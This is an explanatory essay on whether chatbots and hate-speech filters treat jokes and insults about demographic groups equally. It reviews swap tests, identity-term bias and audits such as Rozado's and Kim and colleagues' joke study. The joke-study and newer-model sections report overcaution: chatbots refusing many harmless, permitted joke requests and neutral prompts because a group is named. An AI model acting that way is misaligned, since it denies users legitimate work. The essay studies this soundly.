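# Should AI models treat jokes and negative content about every demographic group equally?

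## The complaint, and how AI systems come to treat groups differently

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to refuse some requests, including requests for text that insults people for their race, sex or religion. Many applications also use a moderation filter, a separate model that scores text for hate and other unwanted content so that the application can block it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users have complained that both kinds of system protect some demographic groups more than others, for example that a chatbot will joke about men but not about women. Some critics think a system used by everyone should apply one rule to every group. Others think protection should depend on the harm each group faces, so a good system should treat some groups differently.

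The best-known examples date from 2023. On 28 January, Eric Spitznagel of the New York Post wrote in *Woke ChatGPT’s ‘built-in ideological bias’ could do more harm than good* (2023) that, according to social media reports, ChatGPT would joke about men but called jokes about women "derogatory or demeaning", and would joke about Jesus but not Allah. Later that year Jerry Coyne, a retired University of Chicago biologist, asked ChatGPT for jokes about several religious groups and posted the screenshots on the blog Why Evolution Is True. It joked about Jews, Christians, Hindus and atheists, but not Muslims. Coyne first guessed that this was because Muslims might take offence, but ChatGPT also declined to joke about Mormons, and he said he was baffled. The College Fix, a news site about American universities, publicised his test in *ChatGPT tells jokes about Jews, won’t produce jokes about Muslims*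 and added its own, in which ChatGPT responded to a request for a joke about men with a pun about cold hard cash but to one about women with a short lecture on respectful language.

Critics used these jokes as evidence for a broader charge, that ChatGPT was "woke", a word conservatives use for progressive dogma. The charge dates back to at least December 2022, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left it, was tweeting about the danger of "training AI to be woke", according to The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*. Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, a USA Today report of 10 February, traced it to a later article in the conservative magazine National Review. Critics also cited ChatGPT's poem in praise of Joe Biden but none for Donald Trump, and its refusal to utter a racial slur even to avert a nuclear war. The poems are a separate issue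 from the jokes about women because they concern politics rather than demographic groups, and a company could fix either one without changing the other.

Such cases continued after 2023. In March 2025, a new ChatGPT image generator would draw "sexy men" but not "sexy women". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that this was a bug, according to *ChatGPT won’t generate images of ‘sexy women’* (2025).

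A screenshot proves very little, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random and its makers keep adjusting it. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed that ChatGPT refused the Trump poem in mid-April 2023, but found that it wrote the poem in early May. It also found that GPT-4, the newer model behind the paid version, sometimes answered "Support" and sometimes "Not support" when given the same statement about prosecuting shoplifters several times. Responses to requests for religious jokes were just as inconsistent. Israel National News reported that after an Israeli user publicised the contrast between Jews and Muslims, some people who repeated the test found that ChatGPT refused jokes about every religion. A columnist for The Jerusalem Post did get a joke about Muslims, preceded by a caution. Pahwa (2024), in *About offensive AI outputs*, found the same inconsistency in Meta's chatbot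 after an outcry over jokes about Hindu gods.

Comparing a single request about each group can be misleading. Suppose a chatbot refuses half of all requests for jokes about men and half of all requests for jokes about women. If you ask once for each, you will get one joke and one refusal in half of all trials, and in a quarter of all trials the contrast will run in the direction that critics expect. These contrasts are also more likely to be shared, since people rarely post screenshots of two refusals.

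Still, noise probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Coyne reworded the request for Muslim jokes several times and got the same refusal each time, which is a reason to measure the difference properly.

### Swap tests, and four things "equal" can mean

The proper measurement is a swap test, which changes only the group named in a text or request and compares the system's responses. The tester writes *n* templates with a blank in them, such as "Tell me a joke about ___", fills the blank with group A and then with group B, and records a number *f* each time. For a moderation filter, *f* is the hate score, the filter's number from 0 to 1 for how likely the text is to be hateful. For a chatbot, *f* is the share of repeated tries that end in a refusal. The gap is the average difference:

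gap(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ [ f(template *i* with A) − f(template *i* with B) ]

If a chatbot refuses 60% of requests about women and 15% of the same requests about men, the gap is 45 percentage points. Here, "asymmetry" means any gap of this kind, whether it is a fault or a defensible policy.

The templates need care, because swapping one group for another can change the meaning of the request in other ways. "Jewish jokes" can mean jokes about Jews, but it is also the name of a tradition of humour, much of it by Jews. Coyne noticed the problem, asked instead for "jokes about Jews" and "jokes about Muslims", and got the same result.

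Besides its target, the group it is about, a joke has a speaker, who may be a character in a script, and a user who asks for it. In *ChatGPT Censors Muslim Jokes But Allows Antisemitic Jokes*, Noa Gradovitz, an information scientist at Bar-Ilan University, gave the example of a user who gets a joke about Muhammad by claiming to be a Muslim and to believe that such humour glorifies the Prophet. The user's claim changes the response even though the target stays the same. If a swap test varies the user or the speaker along with the target, researchers cannot tell which change affected the result.

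People who demand equal treatment may want any of four things. They may want the same requests allowed, so that whatever a user can get about men, a user can also get about women. They may want the same standard applied, such as "no demeaning stereotypes", even if it blocks more of the existing jokes about one group than about another. They may want the same error rates, so that the system wrongly blocks harmless text and wrongly allows hateful text equally often for each group. Or they may want the same harm prevented, which could mean stricter blocking of content about groups that face more abuse.

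These can conflict. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, gives a simulated example. A filter rates comments about tall, average and short people for toxicity, and gives every comment about short people a higher score, even the harmless ones. It ranks toxic comments above harmless ones equally well within each group, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the comments are pooled, the figure drops to 0.79 because harmless comments about short people often outscore toxic comments about everyone else.

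A website has to choose a cut-off score for blocking comments. If it uses one cut-off for everyone, it applies the same standard but wrongly blocks far more comments about short people than about tall people. If it sets a higher cut-off for short people, it can even out the error rates, but then it will allow some comments about short people with scores that would get comments about tall people blocked. Each choice is equal in only one of these ways, and the only way to achieve both is to fix the scores themselves.

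### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Unequal treatment can arise in the chatbot or in the filter, and the two need separate explanations. In the joke examples, the refusals came from the chatbot, which declined in its own words.

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes both joke collections and racist message boards. Human raters then mark the model's answers as better or worse, and further training shifts it towards the kind of answers they prefer. Raters see only a sample of answers, so the model has to generalise from their ratings, and nobody specifies exactly how. Written rules guide this work. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT's guidelines of July 2022, updated that December, ruled out content that promotes hate "based on a protected characteristic", which means a trait such as race, sex or religion that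 a rule covers for everyone. That wording protects men as much as women, so the rule cannot by itself explain why ChatGPT joked about men and not women.

There are several guesses about why models treat groups differently, none of them tested. Levin (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn’t “Woke”*, proposes that training against hateful answers also teaches a model, without anyone intending it, to avoid whatever tends to appear near slurs in online text, including harmless subjects. The idea is plausible for the political slant Levin was explaining, but the main evidence is ChatGPT's own account of why it refused the Trump poem, and Levin warns in the same essay against reading much into any single answer. It is a poor explanation for how models treat religious groups, because Levin lists Jews beside Muslims among the favourite targets of extremist forums, and a model that had learned to avoid such subjects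 should have refused both.

Ynetnews' *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine* found that GPT-4 consistently refused to joke about Muslims but readily told jokes about Jews, including one about stinginess. Itamar Golan, who runs a security company for AI systems, suggested to the site that the training text more often presents Muslims as a minority to treat with care. The longer version of the Ynetnews report also raised the possibility that some raters let antisemitic jokes pass because they shared the stereotypes. Gradovitz spoke of preset sensitivity levels for particular topics. OpenAI had not replied to the site's questions.

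According to the report, GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version, refused jokes about both groups. Golan said that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less cautious after users complained. If so, the asymmetry may have come from loosening the model only partially. A system that refuses all such jokes treats every group alike, but relaxing it can remove some refusals before others.

The difference may also be deliberate policy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Guynn that ChatGPT's training makes it sensitive when answering questions about "marginalized or vulnerable groups". That would be group-differential protection, which means guarding some groups more strongly because they face more harm. Raters could also introduce the same tilt without being instructed to. Brookings reported that Altman named raters' bias as the one that worried him most. ChatGPT's own explanations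 don't settle the cause, since it told The College Fix that it tried to avoid potentially offensive jokes about specific groups and then told the joke about men.

### How a group's name comes to raise a hate score

The cause is much better understood for moderation filters. Developers collect texts, people label each one as hateful or acceptable, and a model learns to predict the labels. An application then blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. If the collected texts mention a group mostly to abuse it, the group's name predicts the hateful label almost as well as the abuse does, so training does little to teach the model the difference. The result is identity-term bias, a tendency to score a text higher because it names a group, whatever it says about that group.

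Dixon and colleagues documented this years before ChatGPT. They trained a filter on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and found that it gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will usually be right on such data, but it will misjudge nearly every gay person who mentions being gay.

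In the same counts, "white" appeared in 0.9% of toxic comments and 0.7% of all comments, and "black" in 0.7% and 0.6%. On Wikipedia's discussion pages, at least, the two words were about equally associated with toxicity. Identity-term bias depends on what people wrote in the training texts, so it need not match anyone's list of vulnerable groups.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues ran a swap test on 77,000 sentences made from templates, half of them toxic. With one threshold for all terms, the rate of false alarms varied widely from term to term. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to bring each word's share of toxic examples in line with the data as a whole. Their measure of how far false-alarm rates differed between terms fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages did not help (77.72),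 so the improvement came from balancing the examples. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Much of the gap remained, and a later paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), lists other possible sources, including who uses a site, the labellers' prejudices, and how researchers pick the comments to label.

OpenAI's own filter had the same problem. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that earlier versions classified the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, even though OpenAI's definitions allow neutral mentions of a group. The filter could also flag "all immigrants.", because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were labeled "undesired". Testers also found high hate scores for "I hate black cats!"

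To fix this, OpenAI's researchers created contrasting examples from templates that tended to trigger the filter, such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled the blank with either a group, which made a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, which made a safe one, so that neither the insult nor the group's name would be enough on its own to trigger the filter. Adding 69,000 such examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the filter's score on hate from 0.417 to 0.551, and adding labelled samples of real users' text then raised it to 0.843. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a filter catches more hateful text with fewer false alarms.

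Those figures measure overall quality, though, and a filter can get better at detecting hate in general while keeping a wide gap between groups. Markov and colleagues claim only that the new data reduced bias "to some degree". The template as they describe it also never pairs a group with a harmless remark, which is the kind of case the filter got wrong with "black women."

The paper doesn't list the groups that went into the blank. It gives one example, Latino, and defines hateful content as content aimed at "specific chosen groups", without naming them. If the groups included "Latinos" and "women" but not "white people" or "men", the filter would be trained on many examples in which an insult to women counts as hate and none in which the same insult to men does. It would probably score the two differently, even if nobody at OpenAI had decided that insulting men was acceptable.

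The writer Brian Chau noticed these templates early. In UnHerd (2022), Chau presented them as a policy that would label unwelcome survey findings about groups as hate, while conceding that none of the paper's authors looked like an overt partisan. That complaint is about blocking too much, and it would apply just as well to a filter that treated groups equally by blocking such findings about all of them. Finding out whether OpenAI's filter treated groups unevenly requires either the list or a swap test on the finished product.

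## What the tests have measured

### Insults and OpenAI's 2023 filter

In March 2023, Rozado (2023) published a swap test of the finished filter in *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences, then ran them all through OpenAI's January 2023 filter for each of 78 group names. On average, the same insult got a higher hate score when it was about women than about men, about liberals than about conservatives, and about Democrats than about Republicans. Other templates and other adjective lists, of 26 to 820 words, gave similar results.

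Rozado reports the size of these gaps as eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the group's name. It was 0.078 for women and men, 0.066 across eight ideological labels and 0.024 across four party labels. So about 8% of the variation among the sentences about women and men depended on which sex they named, and the rest on the adjective and the template. With two equal sets of sentences, that means an average gap of almost 0.6 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a medium-sized effect.

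The eta squared figure may understate how consistent the gap was. Each sentence about women was matched with one about men that was otherwise identical, so a paired comparison would cancel out the differences between harsh and mild adjectives. Eta squared instead counts those differences as variation that the group doesn't explain. However, Rozado's charts describe average hate scores as the likelihood of flagging. These are different, because a gap in scores changes what a website blocks only when it moves a sentence across the cut-off.

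Rozado concluded that the filter was often, but not always, more likely to treat an insult as hateful if the left regards its target as disadvantaged. Much of the ranking fits this pattern, with disabled, Black and gay people at the top, women 21st, men 51st and wealthy people last. But Rozado also noted exceptions, including that Democrats scored above Republicans, though few people think of Democrats as a disadvantaged group, and that elderly, poor and uneducated people all scored low. Poor people ranked below men. Other placements are also hard to explain by vulnerability. White people came one place above Native Americans, and "non-disabled" and "people without a disability" came just above both.

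Nobody sets out to give people without disabilities special protection, so the filter was probably reacting in part to the word "disabled". Similarly, "Blacks" ranked second while "African Americans" ranked 19th, and "right-wing people" ranked above "leftists". Identity-term bias would produce rankings like these, but this explanation is an inference from their order, since Rozado didn't test what caused the scores. The rankings make a deliberate hierarchy less likely, but the gap between women and men is still just as large.

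Rozado does not seem to have repeated the test. The posts on Rozado's blog from February 2024 to May 2025 are mostly about political leanings, with one on hiring. Rozado (2026) found that a candidate's gender or ethnicity, or even the order of the candidates, can influence which one a model selects for a job. OpenAI replaced the filter in 2024. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, which describes the replacement, repeats the earlier paper's figures for how well the filter detected hate overall and its claim that curated training examples reduce bias "to some degree".

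### What a high hate score does for a group

In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems: the newer OpenAI filter, a filter from Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four chatbots asked to rate text for hate. They generated 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Most were hateful, such as "All [group] are criminals", and many also called for violence.

Averaged over the seven systems, hateful sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.822, race 0.786, gender 0.769, religion 0.737 and disability 0.719. Sentences about age scored 0.599, class 0.576, and education and ideology 0.557 each. The ranking appears to favour the characteristics that anti-discrimination law usually covers, but many of the 125 "groups" are slurs, and a slur raises the score by itself. The list has five sexual slurs and only a few neutral terms for sexual orientation, so the top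 score partly reflects the choice of words.

The systems scored identical text very differently. For hateful sentences about Christians, Mistral's filter gave an average of 0.970, OpenAI's 0.814, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.642, and GPT-4o and Perspective 0.588. Most of this spread was not specific to Christians. Over all groups, Mistral's filter averaged 0.943 and Perspective 0.514, a wider gap than the one for Christians. OpenAI's filter also scored attacks on Christians about twice as high as attacks on "woke people" (0.417), which a simple progressive bias would not predict.

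OpenAI's and Mistral's filters each appeared to use one cut-off for every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral. A single cut-off can still lead to unequal treatment if the filter scores comparable comments differently depending on the group, as in the simulated comments about tall and short people. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that the bias may have moved from the cut-off to the scores. The chatbots gave a verdict as well as a score, and the score at which their verdict changed from "acceptable" to "hateful" varied from group to group.

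The list includes both women and men, so this data could have shown whether the gap Rozado found between them persisted in newer systems. But the paper doesn't report their scores.

Lelkes says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* that the inconsistencies leave some communities "far more vulnerable to online hate than others". That is true if a high score means protection, but filters also give high scores to harmless text. Mistral's filter scored compliments to Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Few people will object to that mistake, but the same kind of error can block harmless posts by the groups a filter is supposed to protect.

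For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to commercial filters from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw between March and August 2024, using text already labelled as hateful or harmless. They found that the filters blocked acceptable text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, a problem known as over-moderation. The filters often mistook replies to hate speech, reclaimed slurs and plain descriptions for hate. In one of the worst cases, Google's service received 400 sentences about Jews, half of them hateful, and flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

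Hartmann and colleagues also tested the effect of replacing a minority's name with that of the corresponding majority. Most minority names raised the score, and LGBTQIA+ terms raised it most. The effect was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for "LGBTQ+", which also suggests that the particular word matters. Terms for Latinos mostly scored lower than the "white" equivalent. OpenAI's filter was the least biased of the five.

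These gaps were generally larger for harmless text than for hateful text, because an insult had often already pushed the score close to its maximum. This result is the closest thing to a later check on Rozado's finding, and it suggests that the target matters less when the language is bad enough. It also means that the bias mostly affects people who mention a group without insulting anyone. The filters still missed a lot of hate that avoided slurs and obvious group names. On a set of such texts, OpenAI's filter missed 33% of the hateful examples and Jigsaw's Perspective missed 75%.

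### Jokes with the speaker and target reversed

In 2023, people mostly complained that chatbots refused to write jokes, and filter audits don't measure those refusals. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, gave five chatbots 80 joke requests with blanks for a speaker and a target. They filled the blanks from a list of 33 identities and then swapped the speaker and target, so a joke from a White person about a Black person became a joke from a Black person about a White person. Half of the requests were benign, such as one for a lighthearted joke about the target's hairstyle, and half were openly malicious, such as one for a joke attacking the target for being lazy.

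GPT-4o judged whether each response contained the joke that the user had asked for. A milder substitute counted as a refusal, and a joke with a disclaimer did not. A human annotator agreed with these judgements on 97% of a sample of 1,540. If RR is the percentage of the 80 requests that a model refused, the asymmetric refusal rate for two identities is:

ARR(A, B) = | RR(A about B) − RR(B about A) |

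The table gives the pair of identities with the largest gaps in each category, in percentage points. In every row, the models refused jokes about the first identity more often.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor / wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Physically disabled / able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
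| Black / White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Gay / straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Yemeni / American | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Fat / skinny | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Janitor / software engineer | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Female / male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Jewish / atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Senior citizen / teenager | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

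For Black and White people, GPT-4o's 43.8-point gap means that it refused 35 more of the 80 requests when the White person was joking about the Black person than when the roles were reversed. Grok 4's 25-point gap means 20 more refusals. The paper also breaks GPT-4o's refusals down by type, and those percentages work out to whole numbers of requests only if it refused 75 of the 80 jokes about Black people and 40 of the 80 about White people. Since only 40 of the requests were malicious, at least 35 of the 75 refusals must have been for requests that the researchers wrote to be harmless. So GPT-4o did more than block abuse of Black people, and it also refused half of the jokes about White people.

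The abstract says that models refuse jokes from privileged speakers "up to 67.5% more often". That figure is Claude's gap for poor and wealthy people. It is a difference in percentage points, equal to 54 of the 80 requests, but is easy to misread as a ratio. A model that refused 20% of requests in one direction and 87.5% in the other would have the same gap, but would refuse more than four times as often in the second direction.

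Each row also shows the most extreme pair in its category, so a typical pair differs by less. Christians and atheists differed by only 3.5 points on average across the five models. Several of the 2023 complaints were about Christians and Muslims. Leaving out Grok, the models refused 73% of jokes by Christians about Muslims and 60% of jokes by Muslims about Christians, a difference of 13 points.

Reversing a pair changes the speaker as well as the target, so Kim and colleagues also ran every request without a speaker. Naming a White speaker raised GPT-4o's refusals of jokes about Black people by 10 points, while naming a Black speaker did not significantly change any model's refusals of jokes about White people. Most of GPT-4o's gap therefore probably comes from the target. The speaker mattered much more when people joked about their own group. GPT-4o's refusals of these jokes fell by 35 points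 for Black speakers and 33.75 points for White speakers.

Kim and colleagues found that models generally permit jokes that "punch up" at people with more power and refuse those that "punch down". The table supports this, even for groups that hate-speech policies rarely list as protected. For example, four of the five models were much more willing to let janitors mock software engineers than the reverse. That looks more like something the models generalised from their training than a written rule. Chatbots and filters also rank groups differently. Poor people have the largest gap for two of these chatbots but were among the less protected groups in Rozado's test.

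The researchers included Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to see whether a model trained with fewer restrictions would behave differently. It mostly did, with gaps of 6.3 points or less, none statistically significant, on eight of the ten pairs, including women and men, where 6.3 points is five requests. The exceptions were disability, at 10 points, and race. Grok treated groups the most equally overall, but its Black–White gap was larger than Claude's. A small gap doesn't mean that a model will tell any joke, because a model that refused every request would have a gap of zero.

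In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the text of each joke the same and asked the models what its teller intended. When a White speaker told a Black listener jokes about Chinese people, the models judged the intent malicious 73.1% of the time. When a Black speaker told a White listener the same jokes, they did so 44.3% of the time. The jokes were identical and neither person was Chinese, so only the identities of the speaker and listener can explain the difference. The researchers also wanted to include jokes about White people and rich people, but found too few in the existing collection they used, which had 119 usable jokes about Black people, 72 about women and 21 about men.

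Roger Saumure, Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni noticed that ChatGPT often added exaggerated or stereotypical traits when they asked it to make images "funnier", according to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*. This led them to study whether humour in AI systems reinforces stereotypes. A chatbot that refuses to write a joke about a group can thus still use stereotypes when someone asks it to be funny.

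### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all five chatbots in the joke test. Three studies from 2026 cover some newer models, but none includes requests for jokes.

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, including 17.8% of those that mentioned a "Black person", and none of the Swahili ones. It was probably reacting to English words rather than to the prompts' meaning, which translation should have largely preserved. Google's Gemini refused nothing in either language, so such refusals are avoidable.

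*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise found that naming a group could be enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt. It also found that models often resisted attacks on prominent racial and religious groups better than attacks on disabled people. In the joke test, by contrast, some of the largest gaps were in disabled people's favour. How well a model protects a group seems to depend heavily on the user's request.

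The strongest recent evidence that models treat men and women differently comes from tests of the advice they give. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes their own bad behaviour and asks what the model thinks of it. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, were all harsher on men in conflicts between partners. On average, they put the full blame on the user 23 percentage points more often when the user was a man, and they gave women more sympathy. GPT-5.4 put the full blame on men in 90.2% of cases and on women in 67.9%. Another AI model scored the responses, and human annotators who didn't know the user's sex broadly agreed with its scores.

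In those scenarios, however, the partner's sex changes along with the user's. The comparison is between a man who mistreats his girlfriend and a woman who mistreats her boyfriend, so some of the gap may come from greater concern for female victims. A second set of scenarios, about conflicts at work and in public, changes only the user's sex. In that set, the average gap in full blame dropped to about 6 points, and GPT-5.4's dropped to 2.6. The second set is a cleaner test of whether a model holds men and women to the same standard, but it covers different kinds of conflict, so the victim's sex may not explain the whole drop.

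## The arguments for one rule and for different protections

A swap test can reveal a gap, but people still disagree about whether the gap is a fault.

### The case for one rule

On the same-rule view, a system that will say something about one group should be willing to say it about any other. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that serves everyone should not vary its treatment of people by race, sex or religion.
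2. A system that tells a joke about one group and refuses the same joke about another varies its treatment in just that way.
3. So it should not do this.

Swap tests supply the evidence for the second premise.

Rozado comes close to this view but doesn't quite adopt it. In the fifth recommendation of the Manhattan Institute brief, he asks society to "ponder whether it is ever justified" for AI systems to discriminate between demographic groups. He calls such treatment a slippery slope and, "in most cases", deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies. This wording leaves room for exceptions, but he doesn't say what they would be.

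Some exceptions to equal treatment are hard to deny. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the military draft in the United States applies only to men, so a chatbot that told both sexes the same thing about it would be wrong. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a defect. The first premise is plausible only if it means "without a good reason", so the dispute is about whether there is a good reason to treat jokes about some groups differently.

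A chatbot that refuses everybody's jokes about women treats all its users alike, but that doesn't answer the argument. A law that banned insults to Christians but allowed insults to Muslims would also bind every speaker equally, and Muslims would still have a complaint.

A better objection is that the same words can have different effects depending on whom they target and who says them. Wang and colleagues give the example of calling someone a terrorist, which may do less harm to a girl than to a Muslim, because the Muslim has to live with other people who believe it. Thai, Borgella and Sanchez ran three studies of disparaging jokes, including one in which a White, Black or Asian person told a joke about Asians. People received such jokes better when the teller belonged to the group being joked about. If history and the speaker change a joke's effect, then the two versions in a swap test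 are not equivalent, even though their wording is otherwise the same.

Defenders of one rule can accept all of this and reply that the rule should name the harmful feature instead of the group. "Don't call people terrorists because of their religion" covers both Muslims and Christians, though it will protect Muslims more often because people accuse them more often. Wang and colleagues use a principle of this kind in one of their tests, where they hold that an assumption does more harm if it fits a stereotype. That would count against jokes about men being violent as well as jokes about women being bad drivers. Much of the case for protecting particular groups is a case for guarding against stereotypes, which also exist about majorities.

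Applying the same rule to every group also avoids the practical problem of deciding which groups are vulnerable, since the answer depends on the place and time. Wang and colleagues' own test suite has 640 scenarios about which religious groups could best claim asylum from persecution in a given country and year. The chatbots in the joke test treated Muslims as less privileged than Christians. That is a reasonable guess in Ohio but not in Pakistan, and the same chatbot may have users in both places. But some cases are easy to judge without ranking all the world's groups. For example, gay people are worse off than straight people in countries that jail them for being gay.

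Special protection can also be patronising. In the joke test, models refused about 15 points less often when the speaker was blind or a janitor than when the request named no speaker. Kim and colleagues object that this kind of leniency stereotypes people as weak and undermines their agency.

### The case for protection that follows harm

The argument for group-differential protection starts from what demeaning content does to people:

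1. Demeaning content is wrong because of the harm it does.
2. That harm is greater for groups that face discrimination now.
3. Rules may follow expected harm.
4. So a system may refuse content about some groups that it would allow about others.

Legal scholars developed the first two premises long before chatbots. In *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989), Mari Matsuda argued for legal penalties only for messages that assert racial inferiority, are hateful and degrading, and target a historically oppressed group. The last condition makes the rule asymmetric, since the penalties would not cover abuse of a dominant group. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Jeremy Waldron argues that people need public assurance that their society accepts them as equals, and that hate speech undermines this assurance. He considers this more serious than causing offence. Any group could in principle lose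 this assurance, although a group with a long history of exclusion has more reason to doubt it. Someone could therefore accept Waldron's account and still want a rule that names no group.

Both were writing about public speech, but many chatbot jokes are read only by the person who asked for them. If harm to the target is the only objection, it is hard to object to a joke that nobody else reads, whichever group it mocks. The first premise is therefore a better reason for a website to filter public comments than for a chatbot to refuse a private request.

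The second premise is partly a question for psychologists. In *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, an article for The Conversation, Thomas Ford compares social norms to a rubber band with acceptable behaviour on the inside. Sexist jokes stretch the band, so that men who are already hostile to women feel free to show it. On this theory, a joke can release prejudice that people would otherwise suppress, but only against groups about which society's attitudes are mixed, such as women or gay people. Jokes about racists don't have this effect, because nearly everyone approves of hostility towards them and so people don't suppress it. Jokes about firefighters don't have it either, because nearly everyone disapproves of hostility towards them and the norm is too firm for a joke to shift.

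Triplett (2011), in *Not All Groups Are Equal*, a master's thesis that Ford supervised, tested this. Triplett measured 164 participants' prejudice against gay people and against racists, then gave them four jokes that disparaged gay people, racists or nobody. The participants then divided budget cuts among four student organisations, one of which was either a gay group or a racist one. Among those who had read the anti-gay jokes, prejudice against gay people strongly predicted how much they cut from the gay group, with a standardised coefficient of 0.61, where 0 means no relationship. The coefficient was 0.10 after neutral jokes and 0.13 after jokes about racists, neither statistically significant. Attitudes to racists did not significantly predict cuts to the racist group after any of the jokes.

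In an online experiment with 101 people, Ford's group similarly found that prejudiced participants became more tolerant of discrimination after reading jokes about Muslims than after reading serious statements of the same views. If that is right, "it's only a joke" is a poor reason for a system to treat jokes more leniently than blunt insults.

These experiments give some support to the claim that jokes about gay people and Muslims can do harm, but much less to the claim that jokes about other groups don't. Triplett's design had six combinations of joke and organisation, with about 27 people in each. For the racist group, the coefficient after anti-racist jokes was 0.30. That is not significant in a sample that small, but it is also hard to distinguish from 0.61. A larger study might have found an effect for both.

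The bigger problem is that Triplett compared gay people with racists, while people who complain about chatbots want to know about men, White people and Christians. The theory doesn't obviously cover majorities, which most people neither despise like racists nor revere like firefighters. Jokes about straight people plausibly release little prejudice, because few people have much prejudice against straight people. But to show this, someone would have to rerun the experiment with jokes about straight people and a straight students' club.

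It is also unclear how much of this applies to jokes written by a machine. In Ford's theory, people take a joke as a signal of what those around them will tolerate. A chatbot is not one of those people, and a user who asks it for an anti-gay joke presumably tolerates such jokes already. But users might take a big company's chatbot as a guide to what is respectable, and if a user posts the joke, others will read it as they would any other joke. Researchers could test this by showing people the same jokes, attributed to either a colleague or a chatbot.

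### Can a group average decide a single request?

The third premise seems uncontroversial, since speed limits are lower near schools for much the same reason. A system could apply a single test to everyone, refusing any joke whose expected harm outweighs its value, and still refuse more jokes about one group. Suppose one in 100 mocking jokes about group A is used to harass somebody, compared with one in 1,000 about group B. If each incident is equally bad, the expected harm per joke is ten times higher for A.

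But a system that considers only the group ignores most of the information it has. A request for a birthday joke about a gay friend's cooking is safer than a request to humiliate a straight neighbour, whatever the average risk for each group. Group averages should matter only when the rest of the request leaves real doubt. In the joke test, GPT-4o gave the group far more weight than this and refused many harmless jokes about Black people.

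It also matters whether the system considers the target's group or the speaker's. If it refuses a joke because of the target's group, the user goes without the joke, but the system has not judged the user by the user's race. If it refuses because the speaker is White, and White speakers supposedly have worse intentions on average, it judges an individual by a group average, which anti-discrimination rules are supposed to prevent. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 percentage points more often when the speaker was straight than when the request named no speaker. Kim and colleagues argue that such scrutiny penalises identity instead of the request. The argument from expected harm is therefore stronger for differences between targets than for differences between speakers. Audiences do care who is telling a joke, but a chatbot usually can't check who the speaker is.

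### When protection silences the protected

A further objection comes from the people protection is meant to help. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, recruited 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard and then discussed the experience in groups. One tried to write a monologue about Asian women and got a statement about "fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another complained that the model was uncomfortable writing about an Asian woman but had written a monologue from a white man's perspective.

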